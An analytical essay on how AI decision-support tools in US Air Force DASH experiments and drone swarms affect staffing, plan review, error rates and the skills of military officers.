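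The swarm also needed people to change batteries and someone to walk through the launch area with the device that revived disabled drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team that divided its people into five roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. The commander set objectives and changed the plan, but others controlled the swarm directly. A claim that one person can command 100 robots is therefore little help in estimating how many people an army needs to operate them.

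The OFFSET result is compatible with a fan-out of four or eight, because the commander was mostly attending to groups. Suppose 100 robots form eight groups, and each group works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The groups take up eight minutes in every 11, which one person can manage. If each robot also needs a minute of individual help once every three hours, that adds about six minutes of work to every 11, and the commander can no longer keep up. A person can command a swarm only if the robots deal with nearly all of their individual problems themselves, as the disabled drones did when they flew home.

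### The Air Force's planning experiments

Planning staffs also have limited attention, and software can now produce options much faster than officers can read them. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested such software in two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and a military team of programmers watch air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft during an operation, and then build a tool for one small part of the managers' work. The Air Force compares how people perform with and without the tools.

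DASH-1 was about deciding which actions are possible and allowed, such as attacking a target or rescuing a crew. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell to a seventh with the tools and the number of valid solutions tripled. The software made about as many errors as people did. The article comes from the Air Force's own public affairs staff. The battle managers also worked without the tools first and then did similar problems with them, so practice may explain part of the gain.

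The DASH-2 experiment, in July 2025, tested software that recommends the best weapon for a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software answered in under ten seconds, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department reported that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

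Two months later, Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind DASH, gave a less flattering account of the same experiment. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in the necessary checks.

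The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If 70% of plans are sound, a crew that writes three has about one bad plan to find, while software that writes 6,000 at the same error rate leaves 1,800 bad ones.

The speed advantage also depends on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the DASH team, told DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were 16 times faster. Claude's times imply 120 times, and Breaking Defense calculated 400 by comparing the time per plan. None of these figures includes checking. If an officer spends one minute on each of the software's ten plans, the total rises from eight seconds to just over ten minutes, which is only about 1.6 times faster than the crew. (The crew's plans would need some checking too, though fewer of them.)

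In DASH-3, that September, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain and seven teams of programmers drafted complete courses of action, such as how to move aircraft from a damaged base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

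The software's score is impressive, but it is a poor measure of how well officers do their jobs. Ohlund explained why in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the crews under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to read about 20 pages of new material and then work with unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew.

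The material was new to the software too, but the software had more help, because the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the guidance so that its program could use them. The 97% is also the highest score among six companies' tools. An army choosing among them before a war would not yet know which was best, so it would also need the other five scores. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, on problems the crew had trained for. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

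DASH-3 also can't show whether the programmers had fixed the fault from DASH-2. The simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers entered events such as airfield closures by hand. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force uses to produce an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, 97% of its results were valid at each, and errors were independent, only 67% of plans would be free of mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

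The Air Force has since made the tests more demanding. In May 2026, a round called MASH linked tools from different companies in sequence to identify possible actions, match weapons to them and draft courses of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a battle manager recalls that one task took his team 50 minutes to an hour at first, and that with the tool they could finish five or six tasks. By then they had also had a week to practise. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way.

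Another DASH took place in July 2026 (Air Combat Command, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*). Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that researchers found the tools could free up operators' attention, but gives no figures for how many plans were viable. Ohlund wants future rounds to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems will be more realistic but harder to score, because experts may disagree about which plans are good.

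### Three hundred options per problem

The two most productive companies in DASH-2 each generated about 300 options per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to review one company's list for a single problem, and 100 hours for all 20 problems. The experiment allowed about three minutes per problem, enough to review about three options, or 1% of the list.

The software therefore makes most of the choice when it ranks the options. In DASH-2 it ranked them by the commander's intent and the changing situation, but someone has to decide how heavily to weigh a risk to a tanker aircraft against a ten-minute delay. Those weights determine which three plans the officer sees, so the commander should approve them as she would an order. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers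 wrongly assume that software leaves human judgment intact if it only shapes decisions.

A headquarters can shorten the list of 300 plans without losing much. A separate program can first check them all in seconds and remove any that break exact rules, such as not using infrared-guided weapons through thick cloud. The software can then sort the rest into groups of similar plans. The top five plans overall may be the same attack with different tankers, so an officer has more real choice when reading the best plan from each of five groups.

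Reading more options is less useful if the reviewer misses errors. Suppose 70% of the plans are sound, and a reviewer approves all of those and catches 60% of the flawed ones. About one in seven of the approved plans is then flawed. If 97% of the plans are sound, about one in 80 of the approved plans is flawed. An army would gain more from software that writes better plans, or from reviewers who catch more errors, than from another 200 options.

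It is also uncertain whether a DASH-3 crew could catch 60%. Recognising a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one, but a crew whose own plans for a problem fail half the time may not know enough to see the flaws in the software's. None of the published accounts gives the number of flawed machine plans that operators rejected, which would be more useful than the number of plans the software wrote.

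Major General Luke Cropsey, who then ran the Air Force's command and control programmes, wanted to limit AI to narrow tasks at first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. On such tasks, officers still have a fair idea of what the answer should look like, so they can tell when it is wrong. MASH made that harder by linking three tasks. A battle manager who sees an odd plan at the end has to work out which of three companies' programs went wrong.

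Faster crews can also overload the general above them. If ten crews each send her one plan an hour, she has six minutes for each plan. If MASH-style tools let each crew send five or six an hour, she has about one minute. She can delegate more decisions, accept fewer plans or sign them without reading. Unless someone decides which she should do, she will probably end up signing without reading.

### Who filters, who challenges and who signs

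The numbered branches of most Western headquarters derive from Napoleon's staff. In a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer compared three alternatives that would make more use of AI agents: the networked, relational and adaptive staffs. They tested them in scenarios of a Chinese blockade, bombardment and invasion of Taiwan, and thought the adaptive staff was the most promising. In an adaptive staff, officers and agents keep revising the plan together as information arrives, whereas a traditional staff works through a sequence of steps.

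Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, propose new roles instead of a new structure. "Data wranglers" would prepare the incoming information, and deception checkers would look for reports the enemy had planted. In an experiment they cite on scheduling teams, people and AI performed best when one person mediated between them.

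Ohlund, of the DASH team, describes a good staff officer as someone who packages "the options for the general", and wants computers to do that work.

| Staff | Who filters the options | Who challenges them | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional branches | Planners | The other branches, when they compare plans | The commander |
| Software menu, as in MASH | Software, by ranking them | The battle manager who uses the software | Whichever commander has authority over the action |
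| New roles, from Madison and colleagues | AI, using data that people have vetted | Deception checkers for the data, other staff for the plan | The commander |
| Adaptive staff, from CSIS | Agents, guided by officers' corrections | The officers working with the agents | The commander |

A commander signs off on the plan in every design, so the designs differ mainly in how independently others can challenge it. The traditional staff is slow, but its branches have different information and concerns. A logistics officer who must find the fuel has good reason to object to a plan that leaves it out. In the software-menu design, the battle manager usually knows only what the screen shows, and he has already seen which option the tool ranks first.

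Deception checkers protect against false reports, which nobody could detect later by reading the plan, because a plan built on a false report can be internally consistent. They would not notice a bad plan based on a sound report, so the staff still needs someone to check for that.

The adaptive staff should catch many mistakes early, since officers correct the plan as it develops. But officers who have spent all night improving a plan are probably not its best critics. The plan may also change after the commander approves it, so her staff would need to freeze a version at set times so that everyone knows which one she approved.

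The colonel could combine the designs without reorganising her whole battalion. Suppose she has 19 minutes, as long as a DASH-3 crew took. The software drafts options in one minute, and her operations officer takes three minutes to choose three different ones. For the next ten minutes, her intelligence officer, who has not seen the ranking, looks for reasons each option would fail, while the company commanders report any problems it would cause them. The colonel then has five minutes to decide. This is no faster than the crew, but the intelligence officer and company commanders have looked for errors that the software and the operations officer missed. If the enemy leaves her only six minutes, she can shorten this check and accept more risk.

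The best argument against all these checkers is that a large headquarters, with its many people, vehicles and antennas, is easy to find and destroy, so replacing planners with software could save lives. Some checkers could work from a distant base, but then the colonel loses them when the radio link fails. A small forward staff should therefore keep at least one person whose job is to challenge plans, and cut the posts that mostly collect and format information. The small targeting cell that used Maven shows how far an army can cut such work, but it doesn't show how many errors its people missed.

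### New posts and lost skills

Software removes some formatting work but creates more elsewhere. A company's engineers had to prepare every spreadsheet and document for the best tool in DASH-3 before the test. In a war, the data on weapons, fuel and friendly units change all day, and someone in the headquarters has to keep them in a form the program can use. If nobody does, the tool will plan with old data, such as the previous day's missile count.

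Armed forces have started to create posts for specialists in data and AI. Major General Michele Edmondson told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2025 that the Air Force had set up a career field in data analytics, but it was still very small. In December 2025 the US Army announced a speciality in AI and machine learning for officers. These specialists can keep the tools running, but they may know little about war, and only an officer who understands war will notice that a plan relies on a bridge too weak for tanks.

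Madison and colleagues also recommend that armies build libraries of "team design patterns". A pattern breaks a task into parts and assigns each part to a person or program. For a supply plan, it might have the software draft the routes, the transport officer check the bridges, and a person take over the drafting if the software's map is more than a day old. Staffs could practise a few patterns so that officers who had never met would know who was supposed to challenge what.

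The DASH tools needed very little training to use, but judging their output takes much more. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a participant in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software suggested options he would not have thought of, such as a satellite in place of a reconnaissance aircraft. This is useful, but the same lack of training makes it hard for him to tell when a satellite is a bad choice.

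Officers have traditionally learned to judge plans by writing them and having a superior criticize them in detail. If software writes a lieutenant's first drafts from her first day, she may become a colonel without ever having worked out how long a company takes to cross a river. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control rooms, where automation left people to handle the hardest cases but took away the routine work that had kept them in practice.

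Experienced people do lose some skills this way. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automated map. A 2025 study of Polish doctors looked at colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found growths in 28% of these patients before they began using AI to help spot them in other colonoscopies, and in 22% afterwards. Their patients and workload may also have changed between the two periods, so AI may not have been the whole cause.

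The lieutenant is worse off in one respect, because she has no old skill to fall back on. The closest evidence comes from a school, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but 17% worse than the others in a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers largely avoided this harm.

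This suggests that when a lieutenant consults the software matters more than whether she has it. If she commits to her own plan before comparing it with the machine's, she has to explain every difference, and sometimes she will be right. Chess players have trained for decades with programs far stronger than themselves, and the best young players are very good. But chess players soon find out whether a move was bad, while a lieutenant needs a simulator or an experienced officer to learn how her plan would have ended.

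Officers can safely lose some planning skills, such as adding up fuel quickly by hand. But they still need a rough sense of how much fuel is plausible, or they will not notice when a program is wrong by a factor of ten.

Practice takes little time. If a headquarters handles 20 problems a day and its junior officers plan one in five of them without software, at 19 minutes each, that takes one crew 76 minutes a day. During heavy fighting the headquarters can suspend practice and make up the time later. Peacetime staffs have less reason to skip it, though a commander under pressure to show that her new software saves time may be tempted to cut it. A lieutenant who starts today will not command a battalion for well over a decade, so an army should test its junior officers without the software every year, while it still has senior officers who learned to plan without it and can teach them.
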